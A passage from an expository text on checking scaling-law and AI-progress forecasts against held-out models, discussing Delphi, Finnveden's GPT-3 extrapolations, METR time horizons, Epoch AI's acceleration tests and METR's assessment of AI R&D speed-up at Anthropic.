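The usual compromise is to hold out the largest model while choosing the form of the curve, then refit that form to all the models. Refitting recovers the precision lost by holding out a model, but leaves no measured model on which to test the new curve. The held-out error is only evidence of how well the same procedure worked over a shorter extrapolation.

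That distance is a serious limitation for small ladders. If the developer wants to forecast a thousand times beyond the largest model, a fair test would also extrapolate a thousandfold. With these five models, that means fitting the two smallest and predicting the largest, but two points can't determine a law with a floor.

The alternative is to train one more model beyond the existing range. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) fits a curve to the best losses at four compute budgets for spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. The curve predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run with ten times the largest budget, and the measured loss was 2.76.

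In the constructed example, a run ten times larger would also help choose among the four curves with different floors, which all came within about 2% of the five losses. The curves predict losses of 1.84, 1.89, 1.93 and 2.00 for the larger run. If the new loss had an error of 0.01, the developer could probably tell the curves apart. But the run would use nine times as much compute as the first five combined.

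Held-out runs can also test a law's uncertainty intervals. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* describes a simulation in which standard 95% intervals contained the losses at larger held-out scales only 61% of the time. The test counted a success only when the intervals at several scales all contained the losses, which may explain some of the shortfall. The intervals also assume that the law's functional form is correct, and errors from a wrong form grow with distance from the fitted scales.

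In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022), Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai argued that researchers should compare functional forms by their extrapolation error instead of by how closely they fit. They also released a set of learning curves for this purpose, which Caballero and colleagues used to compare their broken neural scaling law with older forms.

When a law has two inputs, the developer also has to choose which direction to extrapolate in. *Skaling* uses three separate held-out groups: the three largest model sizes, the three largest amounts of data for each remaining size, and seven runs beyond both ranges. A single average over all three groups could hide that a law predicts the effect of more data well but the effect of a larger model badly.

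### Evidence from more than forty model families

Choshen and colleagues applied this kind of test to published language models. They collected losses for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. In each family they held out the largest models, fitted the two-input law to the smaller ones, and measured the law's average percentage error over the last 30% of the largest model's training.

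The best error they typically obtained was about 4%. They considered this good enough for most purposes, because they found no widely adopted change to training that was originally justified by a loss difference of less than 4%. Predictions with errors of up to 20% could still help distinguish between very different designs.

The laws also did better than a simple baseline, which assumes that the largest model will be no better than the best smaller one and has an average error of 18%. Extrapolation therefore adds information, although a good fit from a modest ladder may still miss by several percent.

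A 4% error is too large for some decisions. On a loss of 2 nats, it is 0.08 nats, while following the Kaplan rule instead of the Chinchilla rule at Gopher's compute budget would have raised the loss by only about 0.04 nats. A law can therefore predict the loss acceptably and still not help us decide how to divide compute between model size and data.

#### How many models, and how large?

Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" and say that more would make the forecast more robust. The models can be small. For the GPT-3, Gopher and OPT families, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest with an error below 10%. The smallest Pythia models were not informative, but laws fitted to somewhat larger ones could predict a model 34 times their size.

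Models closer in size to the target usually gave better forecasts, but a single model with unusual results could outweigh this advantage. Choshen and colleagues therefore recommend spreading a limited budget over several models of different sizes, each with its own random seed, instead of repeating one size.

Five models is a rule of thumb for forecasting, and it doesn't mean that five losses determine the five parameters of the two-input law. Choshen and colleagues also used many snapshots from each training run, so they had much more information than five final losses would provide.

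#### Snapshots and borrowed parameters

Using snapshots improved the forecasts substantially, even though, as noted earlier, snapshots from a long run overstate the loss of a shorter one. Adding snapshots introduces some bias but provides more data, and in these families the extra data usually outweighed the bias. The test may also have favored snapshots, because its targets included snapshots from the last part of training.

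Loss changes erratically at the beginning of training, so including those early measurements could make the fit worse. For some families, such as OPT and Pythia, leaving out losses from the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

A developer who has trained only one size of model in a new family can't estimate how loss depends on size, but can take that part of the law from other models. Choshen and colleagues took A and α in the size penalty, A·N^(−α), from an earlier study of other models, then estimated the floor and the data penalty from snapshots of the new family. Using snapshots from 1-billion-parameter OLMo models, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter version to within 1%.

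Borrowing worked much less well for OPT. Extrapolating to the 175-billion-parameter model gave an error of 37% from 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 15% from 30 billion. The 37% error is about twice the average error of assuming no improvement at all. Borrowing can replace missing data when the extrapolation is short, but small differences between families compound as it gets longer.

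The developer can also start training the target model and extrapolate its loss curve. This avoids having to estimate how model size affects loss, but Choshen and colleagues found that a reliable forecast could require up to 30% of the full run. The developer may therefore spend much of the training budget before the forecast can help decide whether to continue.

### Delphi: 300 times beyond the fit

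A more recent test shows how accurate a carefully planned ladder can be. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, built the Delphi suite with a single recipe that determines the size, learning rate and other settings for each compute budget. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and published its forecast for the largest before training it. They then trained the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP. The forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss, according to Marin's model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* (2026).

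In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) used the same suite to compare several forecasting methods. They fitted the methods to 81 runs of 3 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP and predicted seven larger ones: three at 10^21, three at 10^22 and one at 10^23. The largest budget predicted was 333 times the largest one fitted. They also scored Marin's earlier forecast.

| Method | Average miss on the seven runs, in nats |
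|---|---|
| Marin's forecast | 0.018 |
| Two-input law | 0.149 |
| XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method | 0.128 |
| TabPFN, correcting the two-input law | 0.009 |

TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on artificial tables to fill in missing values. Here it predicted the difference between each run's loss and the two-input law's prediction. When it predicted the loss without that law, its average error rose to 0.053, so even a poor scaling law was a useful starting point.

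The two-input law's error was eight times that of Marin's forecast, although both used the same suite. One possible reason is that some models in the suite were deliberately badly balanced, such as one with 6.7 billion parameters and only 7 billion training tokens. Unlike a law for the best loss at each budget, a two-input law has to describe those runs as well as the efficient ones.

TabPFN had the lowest average error, but it missed the largest run's loss by 0.032. Marin's forecast for that run was probably closer, since its 0.2% error would be only about 0.005 nats on a loss of 2.5. It is also stronger evidence because the team made it before anyone knew the result. But the 0.2% figure involves some luck. If it refers to the same loss that Li and Liu scored, Marin's forecast missed the six smaller targets by about 0.02 on average, roughly four times its miss on the largest.

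This success also depended on how the team chose among the possible curves. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits gave very different forecasts on four ladders, including Delphi. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, from a related project on later-stage training, shows forecasts getting worse when the largest of the small runs is dropped.

#### A forecast during a run

Li and Liu also tested whether early measurements from a large run improve forecasts of the rest of that run. For the seven Delphi targets, adding the first 20% of each run reduced TabPFN's average error on the remaining 80% from 0.058 to 0.025 nats. But only four of the seven forecasts improved, and XGBoost did slightly better with the same measurements.

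In August 2026 they tried this on a much larger Marin model with about 535 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. Marin fitted its own law to four smaller runs, fixing the floor at 1.5 and estimating only the other two parameters, one of the remedies for small datasets described earlier. TabPFN used the same four runs and the first 3.84% of the large run.

Over the next 14 measurements, Marin's law missed by 0.058 on average and TabPFN by 0.022. Without the early measurements of the target run, TabPFN missed by 0.079, so its advantage came from those measurements rather than from a better way of extrapolating from the small runs.

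All 14 losses fell within TabPFN's 90% intervals. This is weaker support than 14 separate runs would give, because successive losses in one run are closely related. The comparison stopped after about 15% of training, when the run's status in the public log changed to crashed. The latest loss was 2.25, already below the upper end of TabPFN's interval for the final loss, which was 1.85 to 2.46.

### The GPT-3 benchmark forecasts

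Held-out tests are harder to interpret for benchmark scores, because accuracy depends on the questions as well as the model. One of the longest-running public examples began in 2020, when Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's results in the blog post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and reported their scores on dozens of benchmarks.

All eight sizes had trained on 300 billion tokens, which was far more than Kaplan's rule recommended for the small ones. A plot of accuracy against model size would therefore have made scaling look less effective than it was. Finnveden instead proceeded as follows:

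1. Group the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic.
2. Rescale each score so that random guessing is 0% and the estimated maximum is 100%.
3. Fit accuracy to the logarithm of the model's loss on ordinary text.
4. Use the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues to estimate how much compute would bring the loss down further.

Finnveden fitted both straight lines and sigmoids. The sigmoids ran from 0% to 100% with their midpoint at 50%, so they had two adjustable parameters, as a line does. The scores looked nearly straight over the measured range, but a line must eventually pass 100%, so Finnveden preferred the sigmoids as a central guess. He thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. Scores on arithmetic, unscrambling words and a deliberately difficult reasoning test called ANLI clearly did not follow straight lines.

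By these curves, near-perfect scores would require at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion in 2020 prices. Finnveden thought it more likely than not that an increase of 100,000 to 1,000,000 times would be enough, but warned that the extrapolations became much less reliable the further they went.

#### PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4

The first test came in 2022 with Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, using about eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden's *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) added PaLM's scores to the plot without refitting the sigmoids.

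PaLM's average score was on the predicted trend, but its scores in some categories were not. It scored above the curve for SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and below the curves for sentence completion, question answering and Winograd tasks (working out what a pronoun refers to). Common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were on trend. Finnveden did not rely much on the average because the categories were weighted arbitrarily.

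In 2023 Finnveden switched to the Chinchilla law for estimating loss, which predicted faster progress, and refitted the sigmoids to GPT-3 and PaLM together. PaLM 2, Google's next model, was again close to the average trend. But its training compute was uncertain by a factor of more than three, and PaLM 2's average was slightly above the trend at the low compute estimate and slightly below it at the high one.

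OpenAI's GPT-4 had published scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. It scored above the curve for ARC (school science questions), below the curves for WinoGrande (pronouns) and DROP (reading and arithmetic), and on the curve for HellaSwag. Its average was again on trend. Finnveden had expected it to do somewhat better because training methods had improved since GPT-3 and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further after its initial training.

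#### Did the sigmoid beat the line?

The sigmoids passed a reasonable test on average, but Finnveden didn't score the original straight lines against PaLM, so these comparisons don't show that sigmoids were better. The two forms hardly differ in the middle of the range. If a line touches a sigmoid at 50% and has the same slope there, the sigmoid is at 73% when the line is at 75%. The gap becomes large only near the top, where the sigmoid is at 88% when the line reaches 100%. The main reason to prefer the sigmoid was therefore its maximum score, a plausibility check that needs no held-out model.

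Finnveden was open about the other weaknesses. The maximum score on each benchmark was a guess, the choice of sigmoids "was never that well-motivated", and each new model's horizontal position came from an estimated loss. The last problem is the most serious for a held-out test, because an error in the estimated loss can make a wrong curve appear to predict the score or a correct one appear to miss it. The 2022 post acknowledges that the Kaplan laws it relied on were already out of date.

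These benchmarks are now saturated, with the best models scoring so close to the maximum that further progress hardly shows. The forecasts were right that scores would keep rising with scale, but they are of little use for judging today's models, because a curve that levels off at 100% reflects the test's maximum score rather than a limit on the model's ability.

### Averages are easier to predict than tasks

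Another 2022 blog post, Alyssa Vance's *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. For each task, Vance compared a model family's improvement between two sizes with its improvement at the next step up. The correlation was close to zero, so tasks that had improved quickly were no more likely than others to improve quickly again.

This is good evidence against extending each task's last improvement, but it is a severe test of whether scores are predictable. Both improvements use the score of the middle-sized model. If that score is too high by chance, the first improvement looks too large and the second too small, which lowers the correlation. On a task with 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If scores follow a sigmoid, a task's fastest improvement will also sometimes come just before its progress slows.

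*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used more models and found more regularity. It collected scores for 36 model sizes from 11 designs, spanning five orders of magnitude in compute. It used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss, fitted sigmoids to the weaker models' scores, and used those curves to predict the stronger models' scores.

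For average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, predictions one order of magnitude ahead missed by 6 percentage points on average. The error grew gradually as predictions reached further ahead. Single tasks were harder to predict: more than half had an error below 10%, but some were far worse, especially multiple-choice tasks. The curves still beat both chance and simply predicting each task's past average.

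Epoch AI attributes the more pessimistic earlier findings to the small number of models in them. That is plausible, since three models are too few to show whether a task follows an S-curve. But the back-tests also found that sudden improvements are hard to predict from weak models alone. If every fitted model scores near the guessing rate, the data contain almost no information about when scores will start to rise. A lower average error doesn't change that, nor does adding more models that are similarly weak.

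### When does a task scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined published scores on 46 tasks. They asked whether each score became roughly a straight line once they had transformed the loss in a simple way. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, behaved like this. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss improves.
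- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction.
- Noisy: the score improves, but with large scatter.
- Trendless: there is no clear relation between score and loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays low and then climbs quickly, roughly following a sigmoid.

The study classified the shapes of measured trends, so the 39% is not a success rate for forecasts on held-out models. A sigmoid might predict performance on some of the breakthrough tasks once it has started to climb. The models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and some trendless tasks may have been too hard for models that small. But a forecaster can't tell in advance which trendless tasks will later improve, so the warning still applies to anyone extrapolating from small models.

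Changes in the setup could also alter or reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, and plotted their scores against loss. The text used to measure the loss mattered:

| Task | Loss measured on web text (C4) | Loss measured on program code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | the two collections follow the same trend | C4 looks much better |
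| CoQA, questions in a conversation | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

Both columns show the same models and scores, and only the horizontal positions of the points differ. The GPT-3 forecasts have the same weakness, since the position of each new model came from an estimate.

Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that appeared in two collections of experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one collection showed a clean trend and the other a score that changed direction. The collections differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, only the collection that covered a wider range of losses showed a trend. They disregarded the results for SIQA, another of the ten tasks, because one collection's testing software had contained wrong answers for it. A strange curve can therefore come from the test itself, so the questions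 and scoring need checking before anyone interprets the curve.

Li and Liu got more encouraging results from the second of these collections, which varies the training data across 25 recipes. They gave TabPFN the scores of models with up to 530 million parameters and used it to predict larger models' average score on ten tasks. The average error was 0.8 percentage points for models with 750 million parameters and 2.5 for models with a billion. Nearly all of the error at a billion parameters came from forecasts that were too low. BoolQ was the hardest of the ten tasks to predict, with an average error of 5.5 points.

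#### Going through the loss or straight to the score

Most of these forecasts have two steps, predicting the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. Marin uses a refined version for Delphi's benchmarks. It first predicts a quantity that is smoother than accuracy, such as the probability the model gives to each answer choice, then converts it to accuracy with a sigmoid fitted to other developers' models. The smoother quantity improves even below about 10^21 FLOP, where accuracy is still near the guessing rate.

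Krajewski and colleagues (2025) argue for a single step in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and fit the logarithm of accuracy directly to compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A·C^(−α)

Suppose accuracy is 40% and α is 0.15. Ten times the compute would raise accuracy to 52%, and a thousand times to 72%. The curve approaches 100% without passing it. It falls towards zero at very low compute, so a multiple-choice test needs a correction for guessing.

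This law extrapolated better than the two-step method on several popular benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that accumulate between the steps. A direct law also removes the need to choose which text to measure the loss on.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and studied well-known benchmarks, while Lourie and colleagues compared different training data, tests and implementations. A developer who controls how every model in the series is trained has good reason to try the direct law and check it on the largest model. An outsider combining scores from several developers faces the changes that reversed the trends for Lourie and colleagues, and a good forecast on one benchmark is little reason to trust the same curve on another.

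## Straight lines, bends and S-curves in AI progress over time

Forecasters also fit curves to AI progress over time, using a model's release date in place of its compute. Each point is usually a frontier model, one that scored higher than every earlier model when it came out. Frontier scores can only rise, so R-squared is again nearly always high. Getting more points is also harder, because a forecaster has to wait for the next release, while a developer testing a scaling law can train another model at a useful scale.

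Unlike compute, a release date doesn't make a model better. Models improve because companies spend more, do research and find new ways to train, and anyone who fits a straight line to progress by release date assumes that these add up to a steady pace. Whether the pace has changed is therefore a separate question from why it changed, though people in the 2026 disputes often treated them as one.

### METR's time horizon

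METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours.

METR's original study, from 2025, used 170 tasks, from small steps in software work to machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours. METR fitted the trend in two stages, which Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out. The first stage fits a sigmoid to each model's successes and failures:

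p = σ(β·(log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The second stage fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons:

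log h = b₀ + b₁·d

where d is the release date. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/b₁. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with an R-squared of 0.98.

An R-squared of 0.98 doesn't show that the doubling time was constant. Suppose fifteen models came out at half-year intervals from the start of 2019, and their horizons doubled every seven months until 2024 and every four months after that, with no noise. A single straight line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons would still have an R-squared of 0.98.

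The curve used in the first stage matters less. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, guyko81 replaced METR's sigmoid with other ways of relating success to task length and got doubling times of 121 to 130 days (4.0 to 4.3 months) for more recent data. The tasks are a bigger worry. When METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure in January 2026, it said the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest.

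### Four curves through the same horizons

An early 2026 blog post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced the two stages with one model. The model assigns each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, and estimates them all together from the task results. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of task length, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Ability follows a chosen curve over time. Because ability is on a logarithmic scale, a straight line again means that the horizon grows exponentially.

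The author tried four curves. The table gives the average forecast date for two horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets. The post links the longer horizon, 125 years, to the AI Futures Project's forecasts of when AI could fully automate coding.

| Ability over time | Adjustable parameters | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
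| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings. The linear form has a constant doubling time of about 4.3 months, so these doublings take almost four years. The quadratic's doubling time keeps shrinking, so they take only 25 months.

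The author compared the curves using a leave-one-out score, which sums the log probabilities that a fit gives to results it hasn't seen. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points, which is very little over so many task results. The test was also weak. If each left-out item was one model's result on one task, as is usual with this score, the fit could still have estimated the model's ability from its other results, so the shape of the trend would hardly have affected the prediction.

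The analysis also included a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, often called a singularity. The estimated date was practically the same as the prior, so a singularity date from such a fit just restates the starting assumption.

#### METR's replies

METR staff replied that their data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, while the post had used only the newer models in version 1.1. They guessed that a straight line and a slightly steepening power law would fit the whole period best. When the author refitted the curves to all the data, the scores differed by only about 3 points. But the longer series has a visible kink roughly where the version 1.1 data start, and no smooth curve follows that kink well. The author didn't try a line with a break.

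METR's estimates and the post's differed more for the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. For the newest model, METR estimated 42 minutes. The post estimated about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and about 5 minutes for a task picked at random. The second figure is lower because a few very hard tasks pull down the average success rate. The post originally said METR's method measured the typical case. METR staff explained that their curve includes every task of a given length, so it is closer to the random case, and the author accepted the correction.

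A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The likely reason was that the post treated rough estimates of task length as measurements, which makes tasks of the same length look more varied than they are. Under the linear form, switching from a typical to a random task also delays the predicted date of a one-month horizon at 80% success by 20 months, but this choice doesn't help decide which curve is right.

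### A sigmoid past its midpoint

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a plateau was about as well supported as exponential growth. The sigmoid they fitted to the horizons of 15 frontier models had its midpoint, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025. METR had said the midpoint of its own sigmoid was far in the future.

The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid because it has three adjustable parameters instead of two, and because Ge and colleagues fitted it directly to the horizons, while METR fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. On the ordinary scale, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon adds 3,600 times as much squared error as a 10% error on a two-minute horizon, so the last few models determine nearly the whole curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the sigmoid only on the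 models they fitted it to, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

A plausibility check would have counted against this sigmoid immediately. Its growth rate, δ·(1 − σ), falls from δ at the start to δ/2 at the midpoint, so its doubling time can only get longer. But the measured doubling time had been getting shorter, from about seven months over the whole period to about four months for recent models.

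Their second model is more interesting because it gives a reason for a plateau. It multiplies a model's basic ability by a boost from reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do in 2024. Each follows its own sigmoid, so the total can keep growing after basic ability levels off, until the reasoning boost levels off too. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning.

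Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first and eventually levels off. In this simplified version the growth rate only falls, because each sigmoid contributes δ·(1 − σ), which shrinks over time, so it can't reproduce the speed-up of 2024. The model they fitted can, because it applies the reasoning boost only to models trained to reason. A third or fourth technology could cause another speed-up, but the data on past models don't show whether one will arrive.

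### The curves against later measurements

A new model soon exceeded the simple sigmoid's ceiling. The sigmoid's midpoint came before the newest model in the fit, so that model was already past half the ceiling. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours as the longest horizon METR had measured by January, for Claude Opus 4.5, so the ceiling must have been below about ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

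That single measurement wasn't decisive, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because Opus 4.6 could do so many of the tasks that few were left to measure its limit. Even so, the result made forecasts of steady growth look too low. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and by March she thought this was much too low.

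METR then added much longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reportedly put the doubling time at 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with sevenfold at the reanalysis's 4.3 months. This result rules out a plateau at a few hours. The second model of Ge and colleagues has been tested less, because its forecast does not diverge from METR's exponential until July 2026, but the latest measurements count against it too.

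The new figure is also just below the reanalysis's 95% interval for the linear form, 3.7 to 5.1 months. This is mild evidence for a steepening curve, though a change of tasks could easily shift the doubling time by that much. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about version 1.1, had already estimated tenfold growth a year and predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. If the November figure is right, that slowdown hasn't begun.

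The measured tasks may also be unrepresentative. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update showed continued exponential gains on some capabilities but weaker results on work that needs judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. If horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October, which would mean the gap is widening. The extrapolations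 came from a capability index, so part of the gap may come from error in converting the index to hours.

#### What parsimony and plausibility favour

The simplest adequate curve depends on how far back the forecaster starts. For the version 1.1 data, it is a straight line, which has the fewest parameters and predicted left-out results about as well as the other curves. For the whole period since 2019, a line with a bend in 2024 is a better choice, because a single straight line misses the visible change in slope.

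Plausibility rules out fewer curves for time horizons than it did for loss. A time horizon has no maximum, so a straight line can keep rising. Even an infinite horizon makes sense, since a system would have one if it succeeded more than half the time on tasks of every length. An S-curve needs a reason to level off. Limits on spending could be one, but AI that speeds up research could instead bend the curve upward. A sensible forecaster might use the straight line for the next year, but give the full range of dates from the different curves for reaching a time horizon of 125 years.

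### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test than leave-one-out. Published in April, it compares eight curves on four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems

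Epoch AI compared eight candidates. Three used straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one break, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five were curves that steepen with time, including a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI used a form of cross-validation that always predicts forward. It fitted each candidate to the early models, predicted the models of the following six months, added one more model to the fit and repeated.

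On the first three measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several of the steepening curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI concluded that progress had sped up but couldn't give a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

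Epoch AI repeated the comparison with different ways of choosing the models, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. It also checked whether dropping a single model or a block of days changed which curve ranked first. These checks make it unlikely that one odd release produced the result.

Epoch AI's test included no S-curve among its eight curves and didn't allow the quadratic to bend downward. It compared steady and accelerating progress fairly, but only the pair of lines and the line with a break could have shown a slowdown, and neither has an upper limit.

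The pair of lines has four adjustable parameters, plus a label for each model, which the analysts assigned knowing how reasoning models had performed. On three of the four measures, the pair predicted later models better than the single line did, which justifies the extra parameters. But the label doesn't identify what caused the speedup, because, as Epoch AI notes, reasoning arrived within months of heavier reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. The three measures on which progress sped up also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best.

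Epoch AI's other estimates show how uncertain the details are. In one analysis, the Epoch AI index rose 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. In another, Epoch AI placed the break in the index at April 2024, with 90% faster growth afterwards, and the break in METR's horizons at October 2024, with 40% faster growth. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, which is too late to have caused a break in April. But with so few models, the estimated date could easily be off by five months.

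### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. For the report, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. A Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), reports that AECI rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points a year afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these ratios of the new rate to the old one:

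| Basis | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The range in the second row is more informative than the 95% interval, which depends on the main analysis being right. The low end of that range implies hardly any acceleration. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case the comparison across developers would understate its progress.

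Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. As with Epoch AI's three measures, progress on messier work may have followed a different curve.

#### A jump or a steeper line

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic made one large jump in spring 2026 with Mythos, a model family above its Opus models, and otherwise progressed at the same rate as before. A jump can easily be mistaken for a steeper slope. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and also jumps by 6 points halfway through one year. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise by 24 points, which is 1.6 times the true rate before and after the jump.

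In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support a pure jump but argues that the unreleased models don't. After a pure jump, later models should rise in parallel with the old line. The unreleased models rose faster than that, and including the newest ones raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump combined with a steeper slope fit the data well. In that fit, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the steeper part started ten weeks later, to give researchers time to start using the new model. A line through the Opus models alone rose by 34.8 points a year. That rate can't last if Mythos models improve by only 27 to 29 points a year, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake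 the larger Mythos ones.

Once the analyst has fixed the date of the break, a jump and a change of slope each add one parameter to a straight line, so AICc and BIC would penalize them equally. With so few models after the break, AICc would heavily penalize a fit that includes both. But if there was a jump and the analyst leaves it out, the estimated change of slope could include part of it.

Noise is hard to exclude as an explanation. dprkay notes that the error bars are very large and that the points might match prior expectations by chance. Capability indexes may also tend to form straight lines because developers write new benchmarks in response to the latest models. The main interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is evidence of some change. But the estimates vary with analysis choices, so the claim that progress got faster deserves more confidence than the claim that it became twice as fast.

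#### A later start for reasoning training

The writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's line became steeper but proposes an ordinary cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, separates the frontier by company and attributes the 2024 acceleration almost entirely to OpenAI. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company therefore doubled its pace once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice, and Anthropic's increase may simply have come when it scaled up reasoning training.

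A trend that combines several companies can bend even when no single company's trend does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 as Anthropic's share increased.

METR partly agrees about how the acceleration began. It thinks factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the increase in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. dprkay suggests this may rule out compute as the cause of the steeper slope, but not of a jump.

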